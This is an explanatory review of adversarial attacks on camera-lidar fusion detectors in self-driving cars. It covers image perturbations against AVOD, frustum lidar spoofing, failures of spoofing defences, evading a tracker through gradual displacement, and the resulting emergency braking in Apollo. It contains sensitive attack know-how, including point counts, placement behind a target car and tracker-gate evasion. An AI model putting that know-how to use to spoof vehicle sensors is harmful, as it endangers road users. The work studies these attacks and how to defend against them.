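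In the pilot, which mixed only 30 scenes, Park and colleagues also compared AVOD's detections with the image. AVOD found 81 of 107 objects at their positions in the lidar data and drew 7 additional boxes, only 2 of which matched a vehicle in the image.

Both experiments show that lidar determines where AVOD places its boxes, which is partly a result of the design. Only the lidar measures distance, and AVOD discards boxes without lidar points, so the image could hardly determine a 3D box's position even if the network weighted the image heavily. The experiments provide less evidence about how much the image affects the score of a box that the lidar has already located, and the disappearance attack works by changing that score.

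Another test in the pilot bears on this more directly. Park and colleagues replaced one input with a constant value and measured the AP for moderate cars, averaged over five trained copies of AVOD:

| Input | AP (%) |
|---|---|
| Both sensors intact | 72.76 |
| Image filled with 0 (black) | 59.52 |
| Image filled with 125 (grey) | 40.08 |
| Image filled with 255 (white) | 25.11 |
| Lidar filled with 0 | 0.002 |

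The last row is consistent with the mixing experiment, though AVOD's rule against boxes without points may explain much of the result. The three blank images are more informative. They show nothing of the street, so a detector that used only lidar whenever the image was useless would score the same on all three. AVOD's AP instead ranges from 59.52 to 25.11. Some images can therefore make AVOD miss cars that the lidar shows clearly, even when nobody has optimised them to do so.

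### How the less important sensor can prevail

Changing only the camera image makes AVOD miss 94% of the cars it would otherwise detect, which seems odd because AVOD relies mostly on lidar. Park and colleagues call the image an "Achilles' heel" that lets an attacker override the lidar, but they do not explain in detail why this is possible.

The linear example from the previous section offers an explanation. With 10,000 components weighted 0.01 each, changes in the most harmful direction moved the output a hundred times as far as random changes of the same size. Now suppose that the lidar adds 10 to a car's score and that AVOD reports the car if the total is above zero. An image from another street changes many components, but those changes were not chosen to lower this car's score, so they largely cancel and AVOD still reports the car. An attacker can subtract 11 and hide the car by changing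 each component by only 0.11. The mixing experiment measures the effect of an ordinary image, which can be much smaller than the maximum effect that the attack exploits. AVOD is not linear, so this is only an analogy.

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion with a different attack in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*. They placed an adversarial object on a vehicle, where both sensors recorded it, and found that detectors missed the vehicle mainly because image features were easily corrupted.

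The evidence that other detectors also rely more on lidar is mixed. Park and colleagues claim that the fusion detector MV3D does, citing Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. But Sun and colleagues left out MV3D's camera input and compared two views of the same lidar data, so their result cannot support the claim. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, independently attacked AVOD on 118 KITTI scenes. They found both inputs very vulnerable and the lidar input more so, though changes to images and changes to lidar data are hard to compare. One of their own detectors, which fused the sensors at the input, withstood lidar attacks on KITTI so well that it seemed to make little use of lidar.

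Newer detectors often depend heavily on lidar too. According to *LiteFusion* (2025), BEVFusion's combined detection-quality score on the nuScenes benchmark falls from 71.4% to 7.1% without lidar points. *MV2DFusion* (2024) reports an mAP of 72.8% for its detector with both sensors, 61.5% with lidar alone and 40.0% with the camera alone. These averages hide differences between objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) found in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* that the camera alone detects a traffic cone nearly six times as often as a truck, and that lidar matters more for objects behind the vehicle than for those in front. A figure like AVOD's 91% may therefore not hold for every kind of object or in every direction.

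### Defences

Park and colleagues repeated both vehicle attacks on four retrained versions of AVOD. One was trained on images with added distortions such as fog and snow. Two used MaxSSN, the training method that protects against noise on either sensor, and one of these also had the latent ensemble layer, which mixes image and lidar features selectively. The last used adversarial training.

| Version of AVOD | Vehicles hidden | Ghosts created |
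|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94% | 89% |
| Distorted images | 92% | 85% |
| MaxSSN | 87% | 81% |
| MaxSSN and latent ensemble layer | 80% | 39% |
| Adversarial training | 63% | 51% |

MaxSSN raised the share of vehicles that survived the attack from 6% to 13%. It had helped much more against random noise, as expected, because the models had trained on random noise. Kim and Ghosh also defined a version of MaxSSN that uses computed attacks, but did not include it in this experiment.

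The ensemble layer helped far more against ghosts than against disappearances, possibly because of its penalty on weights. If the region-proposal network gains little from the image when it looks for cars, training can reduce many of the image weights there to zero, and a ghost then cannot get past the first stage. Park and colleagues did not examine the weights, so this is a guess. They also gave no distortion figures for the retrained models, so the table would not show whether a defence forced the attacker to make much more visible changes. Such a defence would be useful even if the success rate stayed high.

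MaxSSN and adversarial training also made AVOD less accurate on unaltered data, though Park and colleagues did not say by how much. In Kim and Ghosh's experiment, MaxSSN had lowered AP on moderate cars by roughly 6 points, or 8 with the ensemble layer. When Wang and colleagues adversarially trained AVOD, training on attacked images lowered its score on unaltered data from 74.4 to 68.5, and training on attacks against both sensors lowered it to 67.2. The scores fell less, to 70.9 and 71.3 respectively, when they confined the training attacks to the boxes around cars. Hardening the image input also made AVOD more vulnerable to attacks through the lidar.

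In the pilot, Park and colleagues tried a simpler defence that needs no retraining. They reduced each colour value in the image to two bits, or four possible levels, which erases many small changes. This recovered 46 of 81 hidden vehicles but lowered the clean AP from about 73 to 67.65. The test was lenient because a vehicle counted as recovered at a confidence of just 10%, and the attacker had computed the changes without accounting for the defence.

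### One detector, altered in software

All of these attacks were digital. To carry out the disappearance attack on a real car, someone would need full knowledge of the model and would have to alter each image between the camera and the detector. The universal patch is closer to something an attacker could print, but Park and colleagues only pasted it into recorded images. They also attacked single frames, so the results do not show whether a car would stay hidden long enough to cause a collision.

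Park and colleagues tested only one detector, citing the shortage of open-source alternatives at the time. It dates from 2017 and uses one forward-facing camera. In *Understanding the Robustness of 3D Object Detection with Bird's-Eye-View Representations* (2023), Zhu, Zhang and colleagues later ran white-box image attacks on two newer detectors that use six cameras. They placed a patch over 10% of each object's box in the image and computed each patch separately for each frame. TransFusion's mAP fell from 67.2% to 46.5%, and BEVFusion's from 68.5% to 29.1%.

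Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to the stage at which each detector uses the image. TransFusion proposes objects from lidar alone and uses the image afterwards, while BEVFusion combines both sensors before proposing objects. Consistent with this, TransFusion did worse than BEVFusion when they altered only the lidar points. Both detectors resisted general-purpose patches much better. The closest counterpart to the patch that hid 64% of vehicles from AVOD used one pattern for each class of object, and against it TransFusion still reached 65.0% and BEVFusion 61.4%.

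## Spoofed lidar points placed inside a camera frustum

Many fusion detectors depend more on lidar than on the camera, but fusion mostly resisted simple lidar spoofing in the first systematic tests. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Semantic-Level Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and Pajic, 2021) reported these tests, as did the expanded version that Hallyburton and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. The tests began with naive spoofing, in which the attacker places false points without regard to what the camera sees. Less than about 5% of attempts produced a ghost car in Frustum PointNet, AVOD or Frustum ConvNet, a cascaded detector similar to Frustum PointNet.

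### Ghost cars on an empty road

Sun and colleagues had developed the naive attack against lidar-only detectors in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. A fully visible car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 lidar points, ten times as many as their equipment could add. But a car that is far away or mostly hidden behind another may return only a few dozen, and a useful detector must still recognise it. They took the points of 100 partly hidden cars and moved each set to a spot just in front of the vehicle, with nothing in between to hide a car. All three detectors they tested found a car every time, with almost unchanged confidence. The detectors had learned to accept a sparse cluster as a car without checking for an obstacle that would explain the missing points.

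An attacker can imitate a hidden car with far fewer points than a visible car would return. When the attacker spoofed more than 60 points, over 80% of attempts made each detector report a car 5 to 8 metres ahead. The attacker needed no knowledge of the model.

Hallyburton and colleagues confirmed this on lidar-only detectors and then tried the naive attack on fusion detectors without altering the camera image. Frustum PointNet ignores lidar points on empty road because its image detector draws no box there. AVOD averages the features of both sensors, so the image features of bare road presumably lower a spoofed object's score. The 2021 version of the paper also describes a simple cascade that stopped more than 99% of spoofed objects by checking lidar detections against the camera's.

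EPNet was the exception, and Hallyburton and colleagues attribute its vulnerability to the many false positives it produces without any attack. On ordinary KITTI data, nearly 40% of its detections were false, and it produced 2.2 times as many false positives as AVOD. A detector that reports cars on weak evidence will probably report many spoofed clusters as cars too, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

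EPNet's design suggests another one. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *EPNet*, describe a network that projects each lidar point onto the image, looks up the image features at that pixel and attaches them to the point:

F = F_P ‖ w·F_I

Here F_P is the point's lidar feature, F_I is the image feature, ‖ means stacking the two, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The network computes w for each point from both features, so that it can reduce the influence of an image that is too dark or partly blocked. When w is close to 0, the image adds almost nothing, so an image of empty road can't help the network reject a ghost. Random noise on the lidar harmed EPNet far more than noise on the camera, which fits this explanation.

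### Points on one line of sight share a pixel

Naive spoofing fails because the fake lidar points don't match the camera image. Hallyburton and colleagues looked for places where spoofed points would match it. They found them inside the camera frustum of a real object, because a camera projects all points along a line of sight onto the same pixel, whatever their distance.

Suppose a camera sits at the origin and looks along the z axis. A point at (x, y, z) appears in the image at

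u = f·x/z, v = f·y/z

where f is the focal length in pixels. Multiplying all three coordinates by the same number k moves the point k times as far away, but k cancels in both fractions, so the point stays on the same pixel. Every point on a line of sight therefore agrees equally well with the image.

The same formula gives the size of the region in which an attacker can work. A car of width W at distance Z fills f·W/Z pixels from side to side, and an object at distance Z′ fills the same number if its width is

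W′ = W · Z′/Z

For a car 1.8 metres wide at 25 metres, W′ at 32 metres is 1.8 · 32/25 ≈ 2.3 metres. With a focal length of 700 pixels, both widths span about 50 pixels in the image. An attacker therefore has a region 2.3 metres wide, seven metres behind the car, in which every spoofed point projects into the car's image box. A second car of the same width would span 39 pixels at that distance, so a whole ghost car fits inside the box.

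The next table shows the frustum of this car at the distances that Hallyburton and colleagues later tested, from 10 metres in front of the target to 30 metres behind it. The last column estimates how many points a car would return at each distance if it returned 238 points at 25 metres, as one did in their worked example. The estimates are based on the number of pulses that hit an object, which falls with the square of the distance.

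| Distance from the camera (m) | Width of the frustum (m) | Points from a real, fully visible car |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.1 | about 660 |
| 25 (the real car) | 1.8 | 238 |
| 32 | 2.3 | about 145 |
| 55 | 4.0 | about 50 |

Between the camera and the car, the frustum is too narrow to fit the full width of another car, though a partial cluster still fits. Behind the car the frustum is wider, and a real car there would return fewer points, so a small spoofed cluster looks less out of place. Twenty points are about a seventh of what a real car would return at 32 metres, but two fifths at 55 metres.

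A frustum attack places spoofed lidar points inside the camera frustum of a real object, such as a car, either in front of the object or behind it. The attacker only needs to know roughly where the frustum is. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the camera, because the image of the real object also matches the fake one.

Fusion designs differ in how they connect the spoofed points to the image of the car. Frustum PointNet collects all the lidar points in the frustum, including the spoofed ones, and passes them on with the label "car". EPNet attaches the car's image features to each spoofed point that projects onto the car.

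AVOD projects each candidate box into the image, and a box 7 metres behind the car lands largely on the car's own pixels. Without spoofing, AVOD would have discarded that box because it contained no lidar points. The map that AVOD makes of the lidar data also gives small clusters a surprisingly large effect. Ku and colleagues divide the ground into cells 10 centimetres wide and record the density of a cell with N points as

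min(1, log(N + 1)/log 16)

A single point gives a density of 0.25, three points give 0.5, and 15 or more give 1. This scale helps the network detect distant objects, but it also lets a few spoofed points raise the density substantially.

In the yes-or-no example from the first section, a rule that required both sensors to agree rejected false lidar points on an empty road. The same rule accepts a frustum attack, because the camera and lidar both detect a car in that direction and only the distance is wrong. The camera allows a rough check by size, since an object that fills the box at 32 metres would be unusually wide for a car. But at 27 metres it would be 1.94 metres wide, which is normal for a car.

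The attack needs a real object, which limits where it can take place. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes how to create a fake car where no real object supplies an image, but this requires attacking both sensors. The attacker has to project a light pattern for the camera, spoof the lidar, and make the two match in space.

The term "frustum attack" also has a second meaning. *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) uses it for hiding an object from lidar-only detectors by disturbing the lidar points already inside a frustum. The attack of Hallyburton and colleagues instead adds points and aims to keep them consistent with an untouched camera.

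### Twenty spoofed points against 238 real ones

In their main example, Hallyburton and colleagues attacked Frustum PointNet in a KITTI scene where a car 25 metres away had 238 lidar points. They added 20 spoofed points in a random pattern centred 7 metres behind the car, inside its frustum. Frustum PointNet then drew its 3D box around the spoofed points and none around the car.

It is tempting to think that the extra points simply dragged the box backwards, but 20 points are too few for that. If the network had treated all 258 points as one car, their average distance would have been

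(238 · 25 + 20 · 32)/258 ≈ 25.5 metres

and the box would have started from there, only half a metre from the true position. To place it at the ghost, the network that separates the object's points from the rest must have kept mainly the spoofed points and discarded most of the real ones as clutter.

Training may explain this choice. Qi and colleagues trained that network on frustums in which other things often stand in front of the object, such as bicycles in front of a pedestrian, so it had to learn that a dense group of nearby points can be an obstacle and a thin scatter of points behind it can be the object. A real car with a few spoofed points behind it looks much like this. In the 2021 version, attacks on Frustum PointNet worked only when the spoofed points were behind the target, which fits this account. Hallyburton and colleagues left why the region behind an object is so vulnerable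 to future work, but mention overfitting as a possible reason.

Another example from the same paper used 65 spoofed points against a car 16 metres away that had 492 real points. Moving the spoofed cluster made Frustum PointNet report the car at 20, 24 or 27 metres.

### When a ghost replaces the car

Hallyburton and colleagues count false positives near the spoofed points, false negatives for the target car, and translations, in which both happen together and the car seems to have moved. The 20-point example is a translation of about 7 metres. A vehicle travelling at 20 metres per second covers that distance in about a third of a second, so a planner relying on the displaced box would overestimate its safety margin by that amount of time.

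The number of objects a detector allows in one frustum partly determines whether a ghost appears beside the real car or replaces it. Frustum PointNet allows only one, so if it places its box on the ghost, it has none left for the car. An attack that only adds points then makes a real car disappear from its true position. In 2017, Qi and colleagues described a harmless version of this problem, in which their network sometimes mixed up the points of two people standing close together in one frustum. They suggested allowing several boxes per frustum as a remedy.

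*Frustum ConvNet* (Wang and Jia, 2019) allows several detections in one frustum. It cuts the frustum into overlapping slices along the viewing direction. A small network summarises the points in each slice, convolutional layers combine neighbouring slices, and the output layer predicts class probabilities and boxes for each slice. The detector can therefore find the real car in the slices around 25 metres and the ghost in those around 32 metres.

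The 2021 version compared the two detectors on KITTI vehicles that both normally detected well:

| Detector | Boxes allowed per frustum | Targets open to a ghost alone | Targets open to translation | Where attacks worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum PointNet | One | None | 70% | Behind the target |
| Frustum ConvNet | Several | 90% | 25% | In front and behind |

The last two percentages add up to more than 100 because one setting of the attack may produce a ghost beside a car while another makes the same car disappear. Allowing several boxes protected many real cars, but it also gave the attacker more ways to create ghosts. Some of these ghosts appeared between the vehicle and the target, where they are more likely to cause emergency braking.

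A limit of one box cannot explain every missed car, because detectors without that limit missed cars too. Some of the cars counted as missed may have been detected, but in slightly the wrong place. KITTI's usual criterion requires a detected box to overlap the true one by 70%, where overlap is the shared volume divided by the volume the two boxes cover together. If a box of the right size around a car 4 metres long is shifted backwards by d metres, the overlap is (4 − d)/(4 + d), which drops below 0.7 when d exceeds about 0.7 metres. A car that the detector places one metre too far away therefore counts as missed.

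### The large simulation

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million attacks on KITTI's 3,769 validation frames to find out how common such failures are. They tested four fusion detectors (Frustum PointNet, Frustum ConvNet, AVOD and EPNet) and three that use lidar alone (PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR). They attacked an eighth system, Baidu's Apollo, separately in a driving simulator.

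The researchers targeted, one at a time, each vehicle that a detector found without an attack. They excluded vehicles that the detector already missed, because these would have counted as successful false-negative attacks. For each target, they varied the number of spoofed points, from 2 to 200, and the cluster's distance from the target. The upper limit of 200 is the number that Sun and colleagues had reliably injected in the laboratory.

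At target distances of 15 to 40 metres, nearly 100% of vehicles could be attacked to cause false positives with every detector. The same was true from 40 to 60 metres, except with Frustum ConvNet, which did somewhat better. At 35 metres, about half of the vehicles could be attacked to cause false negatives with every detector except EPNet. The share may well have been higher with Frustum PointNet, where a ghost takes the place of the car.

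By this measure, the fusion detectors were therefore about as vulnerable to ghost objects at middle distances as the lidar-only detectors, even though three of the four fusion detectors had resisted naive spoofing.

The position of the spoofed points consistently affected whether attacks worked. Attacks rarely worked when the points were very close to the target, because the detector merged them with the real car into a single detection. Attacks worked better on distant targets than on near ones. Most of the detectors detected false objects both in front of the target and behind it.

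At the best distance, as few as two spoofed points could create a ghost, and 60 points gave results close to those with 200. For nearly all the detectors, the smallest number that worked averaged fewer than 20.

Detectors also have to work with very few points in ordinary traffic. Qi and colleagues saw Frustum PointNet draw boxes around real objects that had fewer than five points, though often with the wrong size or heading. Requiring a minimum number of points per detection would reject the spoofed objects with the fewest points, but it would also remove some distant cars and pedestrians.

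The exact arrangement of the spoofed points hardly affected the attack's success. Hallyburton and colleagues compared clusters copied from partly hidden KITTI cars with points drawn at random from a normal distribution. Both worked about equally well against Frustum PointNet, though the car shapes had a small advantage at middle distances. Results were similar for the other detectors. An attacker therefore doesn't need to reproduce a car's outline, and small errors in aiming individual points should do little harm.

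The lidar-only detectors also accepted random clusters, even though they don't receive a "car" label from the camera as Frustum PointNet does. Their weakness must therefore lie in how they interpret lidar points, so the camera's label may not be the cause of Frustum PointNet's error.

### What "attackable" measures

Hallyburton and colleagues tried many combinations of point count and distance for each target and called its frustum attackable if at least one produced the desired error. The figure of nearly 100% therefore doesn't measure how often a single attempt succeeds. An attacker on a road would have to choose a combination without trying the others first.

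The number of tries was large. With about 11 million simulated attacks per detector and 3,769 frames, each frame received some 2,900. Park and colleagues found that AVOD detects between three and four vehicles in an average KITTI scene, which leaves roughly 800 attempts per vehicle. Suppose each attempt had only a 1% chance of success and the attempts were independent. The chance that at least one of them worked would then be

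1 − 0.99^800 ≈ 99.97%

A very weak attack could thus make almost every vehicle attackable. The attempts were not fully independent, since a cluster of 60 points placed 9 metres behind a car will usually have much the same effect as one of 62. Even so, attackability alone does not measure how often a single attempt succeeds.

The 2021 version helps to fill this gap for the two cascaded detectors. It reports what happens when the attacker fixes the settings in advance and uses the same ones on every vehicle:

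| Detector | Success on targets at 25 m | Success on targets at 35 m |
|---|---|---|
| Frustum PointNet | 80% | 92% |
| Frustum ConvNet | 87% | 96% |

At these distances, the attack is both widely possible and strong, partly because good settings changed little from one vehicle to another. Success against both detectors always peaked when the cluster was about 9 metres behind the target. For each vulnerable vehicle, Frustum PointNet detected ghost objects over a stretch of about 10 metres on average, so an attacker had considerable room for error. If Hallyburton and colleagues chose the fixed settings after seeing results on the same frames, the percentages are somewhat too high, but an attacker could run the same search on public data.

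The figure of fewer than 20 points is also a best case for the attacker. It is the average, across attackable targets, of the smallest number of points that worked at any distance. An attacker who has not found the best distance for a particular car will usually need more. This weakens the claim only slightly, because even 60 points is well within the limit of 200.

Comparing the two main results directly would exaggerate the effect of the frustum. The 5% for naive spoofing is the share of attempts that succeeded, whereas the nearly 100% for the frustum attack is the share of targets for which at least one attempt succeeded. Naive spoofing also placed its clusters 5 to 8 metres from the vehicle, where a real car would return thousands of points, while most frustum attacks placed theirs much farther away, where a sparse cluster is normal.

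For Frustum PointNet and Frustum ConvNet, the fixed-setting results give a fairer comparison, and the gap between 5% and 80% or more is too large for these differences to matter much. The design of both detectors also explains the gap, since lidar points outside a frustum cannot affect the output. For AVOD, it is less clear how much of the change comes from the borrowed image features and how much from placing the ghost farther away. A test could separate the two effects by placing identical clusters at 32 metres, first inside a car's frustum and then beside it.

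### What the attacker has to know

This attack is black-box, unlike the image attacks on AVOD in the previous section, and the attacker doesn't even have to query the detector. Spoofed points in a frustum are also mostly consistent with the camera image, whereas the pixel changes of Park and colleagues had to overcome correct lidar data.

The attacker has to find a real car in the victim's view, estimate the line between the two vehicles and keep the spoofed points close to it. In *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023), a later paper on compromised sensors, Hallyburton, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their frustum attack relied on accurate knowledge of the surroundings. That knowledge may be easy to get in a queue of traffic, where vehicles in the same lane are already lined up, but it is harder to get when they are turning or changing lanes.

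The simulation also leaves out part of the difficulty of producing the points, because Hallyburton and colleagues inserted them into recorded scans. Only a smaller experiment with a real lidar tested whether equipment could place them there. The researchers also describe the KITTI dataset as small and possibly unrepresentative of everyday driving.

BEVFusion predicts distance from the image before combining the sensors, which none of the four fusion detectors in the simulation does. In principle, this could help against the attack. If BEVFusion correctly estimates that the car in the image is 25 metres away, it places few of the car's image features at 32 metres, so the ghost receives little support from the camera. But this helps only if the detector has learned to require that support. BEVFusion's heavy dependence on lidar gives some reason to doubt that it has, and the experiments of Hallyburton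 and colleagues do not resolve the question.

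## The frustum attack against defences, tracking and real lidars

A ghost car in one frame does no harm if the vehicle's software discards it before the brakes respond. Frustum attacks place false lidar points in line with a real car so that the points agree with the camera image. They fooled every detector in the single-frame simulation of Hallyburton and colleagues. On a road, the ghost car would also have to get past any spoofing defence and then the tracker, which links detections from frame to frame. The attacker would need equipment that can put the points into a real lidar, and newer lidars make this much harder.

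### Four defences and why frustum points satisfy them

The naive attack that Hallyburton and colleagues reproduced comes from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, which also proposed two defences against it, CARLO and SVF. CARLO relies on the fact that solid cars block light. If many lidar pulses appear to have passed through a detected object and returned from something behind it, CARLO rejects the object as false. This catches a ghost on an empty road, where the pulses travel on to the road and buildings behind it, but misses a ghost behind a real car, which stops most of the pulses before they reach the ghost's position.

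SVF changes the detector itself. It gives each point a confidence score based on how the points look from roughly the sensor's position, then passes the points and their scores to the 3D detector. A naive ghost looks wrong from there, so its points should score low. Points inside a real car's frustum fall within the car's outline, so they can score high.

ShadowCatcher checks the region behind each detected object, where a solid object should leave a gap in the point cloud, and rejects the object if this shadow looks abnormal. A ghost behind a real car is in that car's shadow, so the region behind the ghost is already nearly empty, as it would be behind a solid object.

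LIFE compares lidar data with images from stereo cameras, which view the same scene from two positions. It runs three checks:

- Object matching compares camera and lidar detections in the image plane. A frustum ghost passes because projecting it into the image discards its distance.
- Point matching computes the 3D positions of a small set of image features and looks for a lidar point at each. Spoofed points usually fall in sparse regions where there is no feature to compare them with.
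- A learned model predicts what the sensors should record and compares the prediction with the actual data, again in the image plane.

### How many ghosts survived

Hallyburton and colleagues tested CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher on nearly 25,000 simulated attacks each. They used clusters of 10 to 200 points, placed 5 to 16 metres behind the target car. The table shows the share of frustum attacks that still succeeded with CARLO or ShadowCatcher in place, and the share of real objects that ShadowCatcher wrongly rejected.

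| Detector | Attacks surviving CARLO | Attacks surviving ShadowCatcher | Real objects rejected by ShadowCatcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frustum PointNet | 99.76% | 57.8% | 96.9% |
| Frustum ConvNet | 100% | 80.7% | 70.3% |
| AVOD | 100% | 84.9% | 72.9% |
| EPNet | 99.9% | 90.5% | 64.4% |
| PointPillars (lidar only) | 100% | 91.0% | 68.0% |

SVF requires a redesigned and retrained detector, so they tested it only on PointPillars, where 90.3% of the attacks survived.

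ShadowCatcher seems to do best on Frustum PointNet, where it removed 42% of the ghosts, but it also removed 97% of the real objects. With every detector in the table, it removed a larger share of real objects than of ghosts, so removing detections at random at the same overall rate would have worked better.

These figures come from reconstructions, because no source code was available for CARLO, SVF or ShadowCatcher. The original ShadowCatcher results were much better, but Hallyburton and colleagues point out that its developers used hand-marked boxes instead of a detector's output and tuned the settings on the test data. A real vehicle must rely on detected boxes, and errors in those boxes make the estimated shadows noisy. The new figures are therefore probably closer to how the defences would perform on a vehicle, though a better implementation might reject fewer real objects.

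Hallyburton and colleagues argued from LIFE's design, without testing it, that it would fail against the frustum attack. They also noted that LIFE's developers had named false points behind or very near real objects as a common cause of failure. The argument is convincing for object matching, which ignores distance, but weaker for point matching, because stereo cameras can measure distance. How often point matching would miss a ghost depends on how many features it compares, and only an experiment could settle this.

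The tests also left out ghosts in front of the target. A ghost there would have the real car's points behind it, which is the pattern CARLO rejects. CARLO might therefore stop some of the ghosts most likely to cause emergency braking.

An attacker can also make CARLO reject real cars. When lidar points appear behind a car, either the car or the points may be false, but CARLO always rejects the car. When Hallyburton and colleagues added 200 random points behind real objects 50 metres away, CARLO rejected more than 40% of those objects. It also failed against naive ghosts at longer range, where fewer pulses cross a ghost's position and can show that nothing is there. At 30 metres, with 200 spoofed points, it distinguished ghosts from real objects little better than guessing.

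### Small steps pass the tracker's gate

A tracker removes many false detections without any special defence. Hallyburton and colleagues built one around a Kalman filter, which estimates an object's position, velocity and acceleration and predicts where it should appear next. Apollo and other driving systems use variants of this filter.

The tracker compares each new detection with its prediction. If z is the difference between the two positions, and the matrix Q describes how large such differences normally are, the tracker computes

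g = zᵀQ⁻¹z

and accepts the detection only if g is below a threshold. Hallyburton and colleagues set the threshold at the 99% level, so that about 99% of genuine detections should pass.

Suppose the tracker predicts that the car ahead will be at 30 metres, and its predictions are typically off by 0.8 metres. Along a single axis, g is z²/0.8² and the 99% threshold is 6.63. A detection at 32 metres gives g = 6.25 and passes, while one at 37 metres gives g = 76.6 and fails. A ghost that suddenly appears 7 metres behind a tracked car therefore can't take over the car's track. It might start a new track, but the tracker drops a new track if no later detections support it. The tracker also keeps predicting a car's position briefly after the detector misses it, so hiding the car in one frame achieves little.

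An attacker can get past the gate by moving the false detection a little at a time. Once the tracker accepts a detection at 32 metres, it updates the track's position and velocity, so it predicts that the car will be farther away in the next frame. The gate moves with this prediction, so the next false detection can be farther away still.

*Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) uses predicted motion as a defence in its own right. Its prototype, which compares detected objects with their predicted motion, detected more than 98% of attacks, with a recall of 91% for spoofed cars. These figures may not hold against a frustum attack spread over several frames, because an attacker who moves a spoofed object gradually is trying to pass this kind of check.

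### An intersection and a highway

Hallyburton and colleagues tested the gradual attack in two situations, using Frustum PointNet as the detector and about 60 spoofed points per frame. The tracker received five detections per second. They did not force the detector to report the ghosts or the tracker to accept them.

In the first situation, the target car stood 35 metres away at a large intersection, and all the vehicles started still. The attacker injected ten clusters behind the target over two seconds, changing the distance each time so that a vehicle seemed to accelerate towards the victim. The detector found eight of the ten, and the tracker accepted all eight. Hallyburton and colleagues extended the resulting track and predicted a collision in just over a second.

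The highway case began with a well-established track, which is harder to manipulate. The victim was following another car at about 25 metres per second, with adaptive cruise control keeping the distance between them. Over five frames (one second), the attacker placed false points farther and farther beyond the car ahead. That car appeared to be accelerating away, although the real distance had not changed. The tracker's uncertainty about the car's position also grew, which widens the gate and makes later false detections more likely to be accepted.

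Cruise control would respond to such a track by speeding up, but Hallyburton and colleagues did not simulate this. One second of attack would probably do little harm. If the victim accelerated at 1 metre per second squared, the gap would shrink by half a metre in the first second, but by 12.5 metres in five seconds. The attacker would therefore have to continue the attack, and each additional frame is another chance for the detector to miss the ghost. Both situations are also single examples with distances chosen by the attacker, so they show that the tracker can fail but not how often.

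### Emergency braking in Apollo

Hallyburton and colleagues also traced the attack's effects through to braking. They ran Baidu's Apollo in LGSVL, a driving simulator, with a simulated 32-beam lidar and a high-definition camera. The target car was between the victim and the vehicle carrying the spoofer.

The simulator offered no clear way to alter raw sensor data during a drive, so they recorded the camera and lidar data from a normal drive, added the spoofed points, and ran Apollo on the altered data to obtain its driving commands. They then replayed those commands in the simulator. Apollo followed the target car normally at first. When the spoofed points appeared in front of the target, it detected them as a new object nearby, braked hard and stopped in the middle of its lane.

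The replay is valid until the vehicle brakes, because up to then Apollo issued the same commands as in the normal drive. After that, the sensors' view should differ from the recording. The test shows that a frustum attack can trigger emergency braking, but not whether the attacker could keep the ghost in place as the vehicle slows. It also doesn't show that the ghost had to match the camera data. If Apollo keeps objects reported by only one sensor, as its older lidar–radar version did, it might have braked for a naive ghost as well.

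Hallyburton and colleagues had also planned to place ghosts behind the target, where detectors are more vulnerable. They dropped the plan because Apollo could hardly make evasive manoeuvres. It did not avoid a car heading straight for it even when they replaced its detections with the true positions of objects.

### What a real lidar recorded

To test whether equipment could produce the points, Hallyburton and colleagues attacked a real Velodyne VLP-16, a spinning 16-beam lidar. They placed the spoofer behind a target car, just high enough to reach the lidar over the car's roof. The lidar recorded clusters of false points in the car's frustum, and the team moved them smoothly towards and away from the car. They repeated the test while the car was moving.

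The spoofer and the lidar under attack stayed still throughout. On a road, the victim would normally be moving, so the spoofer would have to keep aiming at its lidar as the distance and angle changed. All the equipment was also in line with the target car. The researchers thought that attacking from the side, such as from another lane, was beyond the technology of the time. The experiment therefore supports the simulation's assumption about where an attacker can place points, but only for a stationary victim with this model of lidar.

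### Which newer lidars resist

How well spoofing works depends heavily on the lidar. Earlier injection studies had relied almost entirely on the VLP-16. *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2024) measured spoofing on nine lidars, three of them older Velodyne models.

On that lidar, the attack proved much stronger than Hallyburton and colleagues had assumed. Better equipment injected more than 6,000 points, compared with 200 in their simulation, and could reproduce the shape of a complete car, so an attacker who has it no longer needs to imitate a partly hidden one. CARLO, SVF and ShadowCatcher all rely on the assumption that a spoofer cannot produce a pattern that looks like a real object. Sato and colleagues conclude that this assumption fails for the VLP-16, even without a frustum attack.

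The spoofed points were off by about 10 centimetres within a frame, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between frames. Frustum attacks can tolerate errors of this size in a single frame, since random clusters work almost as well as car shapes. The shift between frames could cause more difficulty for a tracker, because at five frames per second it would change the ghost's apparent speed by roughly 2.5 metres per second from one frame to the next. A Kalman filter smooths out some of this.

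Newer lidars have two features that hinder spoofing, though manufacturers added them to stop lidars from interfering with one another. Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses. To place a point at a particular distance, an attacker has to predict when the lidar will fire, and an error of 10 nanoseconds moves the point by 1.5 metres. Pulse fingerprinting gives the lidar's own pulses a recognisable pattern. The Hesai XT32, for example, sends pairs of pulses and seems to accept an echo only if the interval within the pair is right.

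The next table shows how many points Sato and colleagues injected when they compared seven of the lidars. For those with timing randomisation, it also gives the standard deviation of the resulting distance error.

| Lidar | Obstacle to precise spoofing | Points injected | Error in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | – |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | Fires two lasers at once | 9,711 | – |
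| Robosense Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 | 1.5 m |
| Intel L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 | 7.5 m |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 | 26.0 m |
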